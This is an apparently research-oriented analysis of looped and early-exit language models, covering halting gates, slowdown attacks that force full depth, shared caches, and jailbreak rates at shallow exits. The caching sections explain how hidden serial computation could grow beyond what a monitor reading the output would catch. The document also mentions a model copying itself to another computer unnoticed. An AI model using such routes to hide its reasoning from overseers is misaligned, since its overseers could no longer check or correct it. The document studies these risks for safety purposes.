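Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn with a random number of loops for each text and no learned gate. The software stops early when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions after successive loops, Σ p log(p/q), falls below 0.0005. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If only two tokens were possible, a change from 69% and 31% to 70% and 30% would give about 0.0002 and end the loop, while a change from 68% and 32% to the same values would give about 0.0009, so the model would run again.

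Huginn stops looping when its prediction stops changing, even if it isn't confident in that prediction. A prediction that stays evenly split between two tokens would therefore end the loop, so the uniform predictions that DeepSloth aims for would not keep Huginn looping. An attacker would have to keep the prediction changing, as with the patience gates in classifiers.

The number of loops Huginn runs varies with the topic, even on ordinary text. On MMLU questions, it stopped soonest on high school mathematics and ran 3.5 more loops on average on moral scenarios. Stopping early barely changed its score on a conversation benchmark, from 5.63 to 5.56. Geiping and colleagues also saw hidden states that circled instead of settling, often on tokens involved in arithmetic. Nobody has tried to build an input that makes the predictions circle too, which would keep the stopping test failing until the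 model reached its loop cap.

Ouro, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, has a learned gate and a cap of four loops. After loop t, the gate takes a weighted sum of the token's hidden state and converts it into λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the token has not already stopped. The total probability of having stopped by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

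and the token exits when this reaches a threshold. With values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the total is 0.10, then 0.37, then 0.685, so a threshold of 0.5 gives three loops. A threshold of 0.9 gives all four. An attacker facing the lower threshold could force the fourth loop by holding each of the first three values below 0.2. Because the gate is a single weighted sum, it may be as easy to fool as A-ViT's, though this is an inference from image models.

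Training such a gate is awkward because later loops usually predict slightly better. Plain training shifts the exits towards the last loop, which then gets more of the training and improves further, until every token runs to the cap. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its exits over all four loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate on a target probability of continuing,

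1 / (1 + e^(−50(I − 0.005)))

where I is how much the latest loop reduced the prediction error, or zero if it didn't help. They describe targets near zero as a signal to stop, but the formula never gets there. With I = 0 the target is 0.44. A gate that matched its targets exactly would therefore never give a probability of stopping above 0.56, and after two such loops the total would be only 0.81. This may be one reason why Ouro tends to stop late.

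*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) points to the reward for spreading exits as another problem. In its tests, most of Ouro's tokens stopped at loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and none stopped at loop 1. Most also stopped at about the same loop as their neighbours, which would be unexpected if the gate responded to each token's difficulty.

The code that came with Ouro does not save any computation. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, found that it runs all four loops for every token and uses the gate only to choose which loop's output to read. An attacker could therefore change the answer but could not add computation. Researchers who report savings from Ouro have used their own software or estimated what stopping early would have saved.

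### Predicted loops and loops actually run

In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models from scratch to measure how much computation a learned gate (a "halting head") saves. The models had 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and could run at most eight loops. The researchers compared the number of loops each gate predicted with the number that tokens then ran.

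With one common training method, the gates predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 loops, but tokens ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops under the standard rule, which stops a token once its total stopping probability reaches 90%. The numbers differ because a token can reach its average number of loops well before its total reaches 90%. For example, if a gate gives a token a 60% chance of stopping after loop 1, 20% after loop 2 and 20% after loop 8, the average is 2.6 loops. But the total stays at 80% until loop 8, so the token runs all eight loops.

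Lowering the threshold did not fix the problem in these models. Training blended the hidden states from all eight loops and scored only the prediction from the blend, so the models were never trained to predict from a single loop. Using only the last state made predictions worse by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as much as the gap between the smallest and largest models.

Scoring every loop separately solved this, but only when combined with a strong penalty that favoured early stops. A 370-million-parameter model trained this way ran an average of 2.83 loops per token, but did no better than a model trained to run about three loops for every token. When Wu and colleagues randomly shuffled the gate's loop counts among tokens, their smallest model's error rose only from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte.

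Batching removed much of the remaining saving. When the model generated 32 texts together, each pass continued until its slowest token had stopped, which took 4.40 loops on average. In a timing test, the model ran 1.6 times as fast as with all eight loops. It would have been 2.3 times as fast if every token had stopped after the average number of loops per token. A token that has stopped stays in the pass, and its later loops still write keys and values that subsequent tokens read. The gate therefore controls which loop supplies the token's output, but other people's text in the batch can determine how much processing the token gets.

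Wu and colleagues picked a threshold that preserved the prediction quality of Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model. At that threshold, tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops, and a pass over 32 tokens skipped about 1%.

### Learned gates and simpler stopping rules

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) asked whether a learned gate is necessary. They trained small looped models, capped at six loops, on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some had a gate trained alongside the model. The others used fixed training weights for each loop and stopped when the gap between their top two scores was large enough.

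The best models without a gate reached 95% accuracy with 1.38 loops on average and 99% with 1.55. Under the same preference for early loops, models with a simple gate needed 2.80 loops for 95% and never reached 98%. Neither a more complex gate nor a new gate, trained after the model and its original gate had been trained together, fixed this. Popescu and colleagues conclude that joint training had made the intermediate states less useful, so a better stopping rule could help only a little.

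The differences between Ouro's gate and simple rules were small in a comparison on six benchmarks in both model sizes, with each threshold chosen on separate questions. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven. It did both in three. The gate used between 2.49 and 3.94 of the four loops, averaging about 3.27. This gave the smaller model speedups of 1.24 to 1.58 times on four of the benchmarks.

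Pagadala found that such rankings can depend on how researchers pick the threshold. The test used 8,517 multiple-choice questions. When the measured accuracy loss had to stay within one point, a small trained predictor saved 2.2 percentage points less of the four-loop total than Ouro's gate. When a cautious estimate of the loss also had to stay within one point, the predictor saved 5.3 points more than the gate. On a benchmark of social situations that was not used to develop it, the predictor stopped too early and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. Unfamiliar questions can evidently change when a model stops even without an attacker, although here they made it stop earlier, while a slowdown attack would make it stop later.

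Another test, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), compared Ouro's gate with a random assignment that used the same mix of depths, to see whether the gate gives the extra loops to the right questions. The gate beat chance only once, and narrowly, but with 50 questions the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The loops themselves clearly helped. The reasoning version of Ouro's larger model solved 18% of the questions with one loop and 70% with four.

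Looped models may also save less computation than they appear to, because an ordinary model can make better use of the same computation. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026), Ouro's gate reduced the computation needed to generate answers to competition mathematics problems, but the model was still less accurate than a model without loops that used the same amount.

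### What an attack on a stopping rule could gain

The table uses these measurements to show the most a slowdown attack could increase the number of loops, which would happen if the attacker pushed every token to the cap.

| Model and setting | Usual loops | Loop cap | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 370M, blended training | 7.76 | 8 | 1.03 times |
| Wu and colleagues, 370M, every loop scored, one text at a time | 2.83 | 8 | 2.83 times |
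| The same model, 32 texts together | 4.40 | 8 | 1.82 times |
| Ouro 2.6B, generating text | about 3.6 | 4 | 1.11 times |
| Ouro 2.6B, 32 tokens together | about 3.96 | 4 | 1.01 times |
| Ouro 2.6B, everyday-knowledge questions (Popescu and colleagues) | 2.49 | 4 | 1.61 times |

An attack can't add much computation when a model's gate saves little to begin with, but there seems to be room for better gates. Pagadala cites Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), who found that in most of eight looped models, the model's top guess for the large majority of generated tokens was already final after the first loop. A gate that exploited this would save far more computation than Ouro's does, and an attacker could eliminate all of those savings.

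If an attacker kept the tokens of just one of the 32 texts in a batch at eight loops, every pass would take eight loops instead of 4.40, and the other 31 users would wait too. This is a calculation based on how the batch works, not an experimental result.

As of early December 2026, no published attack on the halting rule of a looped language model was known. The closest work is *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), which attacked eight models that reason in hidden states instead of text. All eight lost at least 80% of their original performance, but the study measured accuracy, not the number of loops. The DeepSloth tests showed that a network can lose accuracy without slowing down. It is therefore unknown whether a prompt could keep Huginn or Ouro at its maximum number of loops throughout a long answer.

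### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model, has drawn the most concern of any looped model, and outsiders know much less about it. Reports in September 2026 said that it used recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist said that its computation depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI also found that its reasoning was harder to monitor, and people disagree about whether looping is the cause.

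A factor of two is a smaller increase than the word "recurrent" might suggest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before the reports. At the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues estimated for open models, a model without loops could have become about as deep by September 2026.

That weakens the case that extra layers alone made the model harder to monitor, but it doesn't rule out looping as a cause. A limit on layers per token is a poor measure of how much a model can pass between tokens without writing it down, which also depends on how the loops share a cache. Training is another possible cause, since the risk that Korbak and colleagues saw in rewarding models mainly for correct answers applies equally to models without loops. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models that had the same training but different numbers of loops.

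A slowdown attack depends mostly on whether the number of loops changes with the input. No one appears to have said publicly that it does for GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that runs every token through its layers exactly twice is recurrent but not adaptive, and no prompt could make it loop more per token. If the number does vary, the chief scientist's figure is an upper limit on what an attacker could force only if it is the maximum for any token, not a typical value.

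## What protection is lost when full depth is forced?

Limited depth could protect people in two ways. A model that does little work on each token may have to write its reasoning down. A model that answers from an early layer may also be harder to jailbreak, meaning fewer prompts can get it to comply with requests it should refuse. An attack that forces full depth could weaken both protections, but it cannot add layers or loops that the deployment does not allow. The damage therefore depends on the gap between the model's normal and maximum depth.

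### Claims about average depth and maximum depth

A 32-layer model that normally exits at layer 16 gives each token about 16 × 78 = 1,248 sequential steps, using the earlier figure of 78 steps per layer from Sheffield and colleagues' approximation for a model of this size. If an attack prevents the exit, each token gets 32 × 78 = 2,496 steps, the same as in an ordinary 32-layer transformer.

If the developer had argued that hidden reasoning cannot exceed 1,248 steps because the model uses 16 layers on average, the attack would make that argument false. An argument based on a limit of 2,496 steps would still hold, because the attack never exceeds that number. Forcing an early-exit model to run every layer therefore leaves the argument from Korbak and colleagues about as strong as it is for an ordinary transformer.

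An argument based on average depth usually fails even without an attacker. In the first section's example, tokens used 13 layers on average, or 1,014 steps, but 5% of them used all 32, so a 2,000-token answer would contain about 100 tokens that get 2,496 steps each. An attack makes full-depth tokens more common and may let the attacker choose where they occur, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps.

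The formal definition of depth already covers the worst case, because Sheffield and colleagues require a circuit that computes the model's output for every input. For an early-exit model, such a circuit can run all the layers, run the gate's tests alongside them, and then pick the right exit's answer. Its depth is 2,496 plus a few steps for the choice, even if almost every input exits early. A developer can therefore work out the maximum depth from the design, without testing attacks.

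Tests of what a model can do without written reasoning can still miss what the deeper layers add. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added exits to Llama 3 8B and measured its MMLU score at each one. The model scored 31% at layer 15, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but 61% at layer 18 and 62% with all 32 layers. A developer who tested it only at layer 15 would badly underestimate what it could do if an attacker forced it to use every layer.

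### One forced token in an early-exit model

The definition of opaque serial depth from Brown-Cohen and colleagues also lets us work out how an attack changes the longest path in each design. The results here and in the next three parts are derived this way, not measured.

In an early-exit model, a token can use what earlier tokens computed at a deep layer only if it reaches that layer itself. At layer 20, for example, token 41 reads earlier tokens' entries for layer 20. If token 41 exits at layer 16, it never reads those entries, so nothing computed above layer 16 can affect its output, even if token 40 ran all 32 layers.

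Now suppose an attacker forces token 41, and no other token, to full depth. Its longest path immediately becomes 32 layers. How useful that is depends on which of the methods described earlier the software used to fill the cache for tokens that exited early:

- **Copied states.** Token 41 can do deep work of its own, but it has only shallow results about the rest of the text to work with.
- **Layers computed later.** Token 41 gets exactly what it would get in an ordinary 32-layer transformer reading the same text.

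So if the model computes the skipped layers later, an attacker needs to force full depth only on the token where the deep result matters. Copying would also require the attacker to prevent early exits on the earlier tokens that hold the relevant information.

### Mixture-of-depths models have long paths already

In the 32-block mixture-of-depths model from earlier sections, a token uses 18 blocks on average, which suggests a depth of about 18 × 78 = 1,404 steps. This is far too low. The blocks that process every token also let tokens read each other's results, so a calculation can move to a new token whenever its current one is about to skip a block:

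1. Block 2 has a router, which selects token 10.
2. Block 3 processes every token. There, token 17 reads what block 2 computed for token 10.
3. Block 4 has a router, which selects token 17 but not token 10.
4. In block 5, token 25 reads the result from token 17, and the path continues up the stack in this way.

The path goes through every block, though no token on it has to use more than 17 of them. It requires only that each router select a token at or after the position the path has reached, because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If every router picked one token in eight at random, the path would move forward about seven tokens per router and pass all 16 routers in a little over 100 tokens.

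The last token can still skip the final block if that block has a router, since no later block could pass the result on. That leaves 31 blocks, or 2,418 steps out of a possible 2,496. A slowdown attack can therefore add almost nothing to the longest path, though it could change which parts of the text get the deepest processing. A safety argument that used the average of 18 blocks was wrong even without an attack.

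### The loop cap in a looped model

If a looped model keeps a separate cache for each loop, the third loop of token 41 reads what earlier tokens computed in their third loops. A computation path can continue to later tokens but cannot return to an earlier loop, so the loop cap limits its length.

Forcing full depth can have a larger effect in a looped model such as Huginn than in an early-exit model, because its maximum depth may be well beyond that of an ordinary transformer with the same number of stored layers. Huginn stores only eight layers, but 32 loops bring it to 132 layers, or 10,296 steps at 78 steps per layer. The cap on loops is also only a software setting. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops to see where its hidden states settled, which comes to 516 layers and about 40,000 steps. Just 54 loops would take it past 17,000 steps, more than any open model that reasons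 in text.

More loops do not always make a model more capable. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K mathematics problems with one loop and 35% with 32. But Ouro was trained with four loops, and Zhu and colleagues found that it performed worse with more. The reasoning version of the larger Ouro model solved 50% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition with four loops and 24% with eight. If an operator set the cap at eight, an attack that pushed the model from four loops to eight would cut its score on that competition by about half.

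Up to the number of loops used in training, though, repeating layers can help more than using the same number of separate layers. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to answer nested arithmetic problems directly, without writing any steps. In each of the models below, a token passes through 12 layers.

| Model | Accuracy with 10 operations | Accuracy with 24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 34.8% |
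| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, looped four times | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 98.1% | 78.0% |

The approximation gives all four models the same depth, but two of them did far more hidden arithmetic than the others. In a separate test, looping did not let models store more facts, so the advantage seems to come from combining what they know. These were tiny models with a fixed number of loops and one type of problem, but the results suggest that counting layers could understate how much capability an attacker restores by forcing a looped model to its maximum number of loops.

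### When loops share a cache

All of this assumes that each loop has its own cache. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the cache's memory use then grows in proportion to the number of loops, which can make a looped model impractical on small devices. Developers can save memory by having several loops share cache slots, but sharing removes the limit that the loop cap would otherwise set.

Geiping and colleagues describe a version for Huginn in which the loops take turns with a fixed number of slots. Suppose that the loop cap is 10 and there are five slots:

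1. Token 40 fills slots 1 to 5 in its first five loops. Its sixth loop overwrites slot 1, its seventh overwrites slot 2, and so on.
2. Token 41 starts its first loop and reads slot 1. The entry there comes from token 40's sixth loop, so it already has five loops of work behind it.
3. Token 41 builds on that entry for five loops and, in its sixth, writes a new entry to slot 1.
4. Token 42 reads the new entry in its first loop and starts with ten loops of work behind it.

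No token runs more than ten loops, but the chain grows by five with every token. With T tokens, a cap of R loops and k slots, where R is a multiple of k, the longest path in loops is

(T − 1)(R − k) + R

If every loop has its own slot, k equals R and the formula gives R, as before. The table shows the formula's results for 500 tokens generated one after another.

| Setting | Loop cap | Slots | Loops added by each token | Longest path |
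|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, separate caches | 32 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Huginn, 16 slots | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8,016 |
| Huginn, 4 slots | 32 | 4 | 28 | 14,004 |
| Ouro, last loop's entries only | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1,501 |

With 16 slots, Huginn's longest path is about 2.5 million steps, compared with 10,296 for separate caches. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The model would still have to write tokens, because each one provides the next place in the chain. But the text could be filler unrelated to the calculation, so a monitor that read every word could miss the calculation.

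Sharing seems to have little effect on quality. On a conversation benchmark, Huginn scored 5.86 with 4 slots and 5.69 with 16, against 5.66 for 32 loops without sharing, and these differences are much smaller than the margin of error. For Ouro, Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's entries while the model generated text. This cut the cache to a quarter of its size and barely changed the score on GSM8K (78.9% before and after), though the score on a harder set of mathematics problems fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. When they kept only the first loop's entries, the GSM8K score fell to 18.7%, so the later loops' results evidently matter to the tokens that follow. The serving system from Du and colleagues, described earlier, also keeps only the last loop's entries.

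Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the final hidden state of the previous token, instead of from random numbers as Huginn normally does. This creates a path from the last loop of one token to the first loop of the next without using the cache, so 500 tokens of 32 loops each could form a chain of 16,000 loops. In practice, this path may carry little information. When the researchers started the same token from several different states, Huginn soon settled into the same pattern each time, which suggests it mostly discards its starting state.

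A slowdown attack would lengthen these chains. If Huginn had four slots and normally stopped after eight loops per token, 500 tokens would give a path of 2,004 loops, and forcing every token to 32 loops would raise that to 14,004. Even without the attack, the path is far too long for an argument that relies on a limit of eight or 32. With a shared cache, nobody can determine how long the hidden chain can be from the loop cap alone.

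Two facts limit what the large numbers show. First, the chain grows only when the model processes tokens one after another. When it reads a prompt in parallel, every token finishes its first loop before any token starts its second, so no first loop can read a later loop's result. Software that reads a long prompt in chunks would allow one such step per chunk. Second, the model may not have learned to use the path. Sharing was added to Huginn after training, so training never rewarded it for carrying a calculation from token to token in this way. A model trained with the shared cache might give a very different result.

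### Hidden calculation in GPT-6 Astra

The possibility of cache sharing attracted attention because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops its layers. LatentMathBench, an informal test of hidden calculation, gives a model a list of simple assignments to four variables, such as setting b to b − d, and asks for the final value of one variable. The model must answer immediately, and a result counts only if OpenAI's service reports that the model used no reasoning tokens.

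Astra succeeded half the time on lists about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could handle, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. OpenAI's chief scientist had put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone does not seem to explain the result.

The test's creator then found that, on some long but simple lists, Astra could predict the final value without doing all the steps. Two new versions made this shortcut harder. One used only swaps, and the other used only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. These operations can produce any value, so they reveal less about the answer. Every model scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still led the others by roughly a factor of three. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's service blocked the same requests.

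Greater depth could partly explain why Astra's lead is that large. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Cache sharing is a less plausible explanation than it first appears, because LatentMathBench puts the whole calculation in the prompt. If OpenAI's servers process the prompt in parallel, a shared cache would not have let the chain grow from one line to the next.

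Sceptics of the cache explanation also argue that if Astra shared a cache across loops, its depth over a long answer would be far more than twice GPT-4's, and OpenAI's statement about depth would be close to a lie. But OpenAI has not disclosed how the cache works or whether its figure applies to one token or to a whole output. The statement is reassuring only if "depth" means the longest path over everything the model writes.

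Trivia questions gave a similar picture. Subramani put 24 of them to Astra and Sol, at least 20 times each, and told the models to answer with their first token. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave an airport its name. Subramani made the airport progressively harder to identify:

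| How the question identified the airport's city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra could clearly do more than Sol, but its accuracy fell as the chain got longer. These chains are much shorter than LatentMathBench's, perhaps because the starting fact comes at the end of the question. The model can't begin until it has read everything, whereas LatentMathBench lists the steps in the order the model has to do them.

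Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. In an ordinary model, a token that has passed layer 5 cannot return to it to look up the next fact. This would fit the arithmetic results from Zhu and colleagues, in which looped models did better than an ordinary model of the same depth. But differences in training could also explain Astra's lead. Subramani calls the study unsystematic and notes that a person who knew the facts could answer the questions in under two minutes. Subramani guesses that a model would need many more hops to copy itself to another computer unnoticed.

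### Jailbreaks at shallow exits

Najmuldeen and Mousavi mainly asked whether answering from an early layer protects a model against jailbreaks. In October 2026, they reported tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with exits after layers 15, 18 and 21. They used a method called Balcony, which leaves the original weights unchanged and gives each exit one extra transformer block, trained to reproduce the full model's predictions. They ran a standard automated jailbreak separately against each exit and against the full model, using 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench. An automated judge decided whether the model had complied.

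| Model and collection | Success at layer 15 | Success with all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 36% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 46% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, HarmBench | 4% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B, AdvBench | 2% | 28% |

For Llama 3, success was 12% on HarmBench and 0% on AdvBench at layer 18, and 12% on both at layer 21. Most of the increase therefore came after layer 21.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that shallow exits are consistently harder to jailbreak, but their evidence is strong only for Llama 3. The attack on that model succeeded on 3 of 100 requests at layer 15 and 28 of 100 at full depth. For Llama 2, the difference was four requests out of 50 in each collection, which could easily be chance. Stopping early does not automatically provide the protection seen in Llama 3.

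The researchers suspect that Llama 3 resisted jailbreaks at layer 15 largely because it was so much less capable there. That seems plausible, since it scored 52% at layer 15 on a test of everyday situations, against 79% for the full model, while Llama 2 lost much less by stopping there (63% against 76%). But weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because by layer 18 Llama 3 had recovered nearly all of its MMLU score and was still much harder to jailbreak than the full model. To the extent that the protection comes from weakness, an operator gets it only by giving ordinary users a worse model too.

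The exits in these experiments were fixed in advance, so no prompt could change the depth. Najmuldeen and Mousavi did not combine a jailbreak with an attack on a gate, and they leave models whose depth varies with the input to future work. They used only one jailbreak method and describe their findings as associations whose cause they did not test.

If Llama 3 had a gate that normally stopped computation at layer 15, an attacker would need a prompt that both overcame the model's refusal and prevented this early exit. Such a prompt might raise the success rate from about 3% to as much as 28%, the rate for the same jailbreak against the full model. The increase would probably be smaller, because the words that best overcome a refusal may not be the ones that best delay an exit. Either way, the operator would lose the early exit's extra protection and face roughly the risk of running Llama 3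 normally. With Llama 2, the attacker would gain little from the extra layers.

More depth can also make a model safer. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro became safer with more loops, even beyond the four used in training, where its scores on ordinary benchmarks fell. An attack that forced extra loops on Ouro might therefore make it refuse more often.

A harmful request might also get extra depth without any attack. When Geiping and colleagues asked Huginn for help making a bomb, its hidden states took longest to settle at the key words of the question and the start of the reply. If a gate responded to this slower settling, the tokens that matter most for a refusal would already run deeper than average and rarely exit early. However, this was a single example, and Huginn's actual stopping test compares its predictions, not its hidden states.

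## Could a model's own outputs trigger full depth?

A language model can affect the depth used for its later tokens, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the gate that controls the next one. It is much less clear whether a model could get full depth whenever that would be useful. Hard text may lead to more computation without any planning by the model, or training may push the gate towards more depth because deeper passes earn more reward. A model might also choose words for their effect on the gate. Each explanation needs different evidence, and there is far more evidence for the first two than for deliberate control.

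### How one token affects the next gate

Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the tokens of the answer. In an early-exit or looped model, the depth of the pass that produces token t is

depthₜ = G(prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where G stands for the gate together with the layers that feed it. After "The capital of France is", the next word is easy to predict and a confidence gate will probably stop early. After "Its population in 1851 was", the gate will probably let the model continue. A model that mentions the population therefore gets a deeper pass than one that mentions the capital, and a reader would see nothing odd in either sentence.

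To trigger a deep pass with its own output, the model has to pick the trigger word during the previous pass, which may be shallow. If that pass stops at layer 12, the first 12 layers must choose the word on their own. The word also has to fit the answer, unless the model can write it in a scratchpad where odd wording doesn't matter.

### What "reliably" means

Suppose each token has the same small chance p of running at full depth, independently of the other tokens. An answer of n tokens then contains at least one full-depth token with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

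| Chance per token | At least one in 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 5% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 95% | almost 100% | 1 |

In the first three rows, the model is likely to produce a deep token eventually. It can reliably produce one at a particular point only in the last row, and depth on demand requires that kind of reliability.

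The independence assumption is probably wrong. Most of Ouro's tokens stop at about the same loop as their neighbours, so deep tokens may come in runs. If 0.1% of tokens are deep and they come in runs of ten, a 1,000-token answer contains 0.1 runs on average, and the chance of at least one deep token falls from 63% to about 10%. An answer that contains one usually contains several in a row.

Occasional deep tokens are also of limited use when a decision depends on one specific token. If a model must approve or reject a payment with a single token, and each token has a 5% chance of running at full depth, the decision has a 5% chance of getting full depth, however many other tokens do. In an early-exit model, an earlier deep token doesn't help much either, because a decision token that exits early can use results from the earlier token's deeper layers only if they appear in the text.

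### Which text gets more computation

In ordinary models, late layers still change the prediction for many tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the layer from which a model's top prediction stays the same through to the output. The share of tokens that settled only in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In those five, a gate that stopped computation only after the top prediction had settled would therefore run most tokens through at least three quarters of the layers. GPT-OSS-20B settled latest, but it could skip the most layers in the test by Wei, Du and colleagues, which used a different criterion. The depth a text seems to need evidently depends on the stopping test.

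The same pattern appears in looped models. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a 57-million-parameter model with a random number of loops, eight on average, and tracked how much each token's prediction changed from loop to loop. Half of the tokens had settled by about loop 6. A third were still changing at loop 7, a tenth at loop 8 and one in a thousand at loop 16. Spaces settled first and content words last. Stopping each token once its prediction settled matched the quality of running eight loops, but used only 4.94 loops on average. These results come from a single training run of one small model.

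*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how hard tokens were to predict with how many steps the model spent on them. The model, a looped model with 410 million parameters, learned when to stop processing each token. Tokens that stopped at the second step had an average prediction error of about 1.0, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 37%. Tokens that stopped at the fourth step had an average error of about 2.5, or a probability of 8%. However, tokens that stopped at the first step were harder to predict than those that stopped at the second.

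In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), prediction error fell over six loops by 3.39 for rare tokens and by 1.92 for punctuation and single characters. As a share of the starting error, punctuation and single characters improved more, by 67% compared with 42% for rare tokens. These results suggest that a gate's design matters, because a gate that responded to absolute improvement would favour rare tokens, while one that responded to relative improvement might not.

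Ouro uses only slightly more loops on harder tokens. In *LoopRPT*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens from competition mathematics by how uncertain the model was about them. The smaller Ouro model used, on average, 3.34 of its four loops on easy tokens, 3.53 on medium ones and 3.75 on hard ones. Writing only hard tokens would therefore take just 12% more loops per token than writing only easy ones.

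These measurements make it likely that hard questions already get extra depth in a model with a working gate. But they measure the difficulty of predicting the next word, which may differ from the difficulty of the model's other computations. After "Thank you for your", the next word is easy to predict even if the model is also working on a hidden sum. A gate based only on the predictions would stop the computation before the sum was finished. To get more depth from such a gate, the model would have to do its hidden work at points where the next word is uncertain.

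### When training rewards depth

A gate has a reason to continue if another loop improves the expected reward by more than the loop costs:

V(k + 1) − V(k) > c

V(k) is the expected reward after k loops, and c is the penalty for each additional loop. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a third loop raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 82%. Training then favours the third loop if c is 0.01, but favours stopping after two if c is 0.03. If c is zero, training favours every loop that helps and does not discourage loops that make no difference.

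Extra loops can help on tasks that need several steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small models on invented facts and asked them to combine pairs of facts, using only facts that had never been combined in training. Four-layer and eight-layer models without loops failed completely, but a four-layer model that ran its layers twice learned to do it. In a separate test, more loops let a model follow longer chains of facts than any in its training, although too many loops made its answers worse.

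Developers can also discourage depth with a prior, a preferred distribution of stopping times. Wu and colleagues used one in which each loop is three quarters as likely as the one before, which gives an average of about three loops out of eight. Training minimised the prediction error plus β times the divergence between the gate's distribution and the prior. With β = 0.01, the prediction error outweighed the divergence term. The average number of loops rose during training, and tokens ran more than six of the eight loops even under a rule that stopped them once their cumulative stopping probability reached 5%. Tokens stopped after about three loops only with β = 0.1.

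The outcome was sensitive because training weighted each loop's error by the gate's probability of stopping there. Loops where the gate rarely stopped got little training and kept performing poorly, which made the gate even less likely to stop there. Song and colleagues also found that gates rarely stopped early without a strong enough penalty. When they used one shared gate for every step, training often collapsed, and either almost no tokens stopped early or all of them stopped at the first step.

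### Gates trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most relevant kind of training here because it rewards a gate for the results of its decisions. Several groups tried it in 2025 and 2026.

Tang and colleagues trained Ouro's gate together with the rest of the model. For stopping at loop k, the reward was

R(k) = gain(k) − λ(k − k₀)

where gain(k) is how much better the model predicts the correct token than a slowly updated copy of itself does at that copy's own stopping loop, k₀. The penalty λ is larger for easy tokens.

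Two other experiments trained models to reason in "latent steps", in which the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a word. A gate determines when to stop and answer. Each step is a full forward pass that builds on the previous one, so the steps add serial depth, but the gate makes one stopping decision per question, not per token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded correct answers and did not penalize computation. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) rewarded shorter reasoning if every sampled answer to a question was correct, and longer reasoning if only some were.

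| Experiment | Pressure on computation | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, smaller Ouro | Penalty for each loop | 2.79 of 4 loops |
| Tang and colleagues, same model | No loop penalty | 3.19 of 4 loops |
| You and colleagues, GPT-2 | None | 11.74 of 12 steps |
| You and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | None | 5.79 of 12 steps |
| Ning and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | Shorter on easy questions, longer on hard ones | 1.76 steps, down from 6 |

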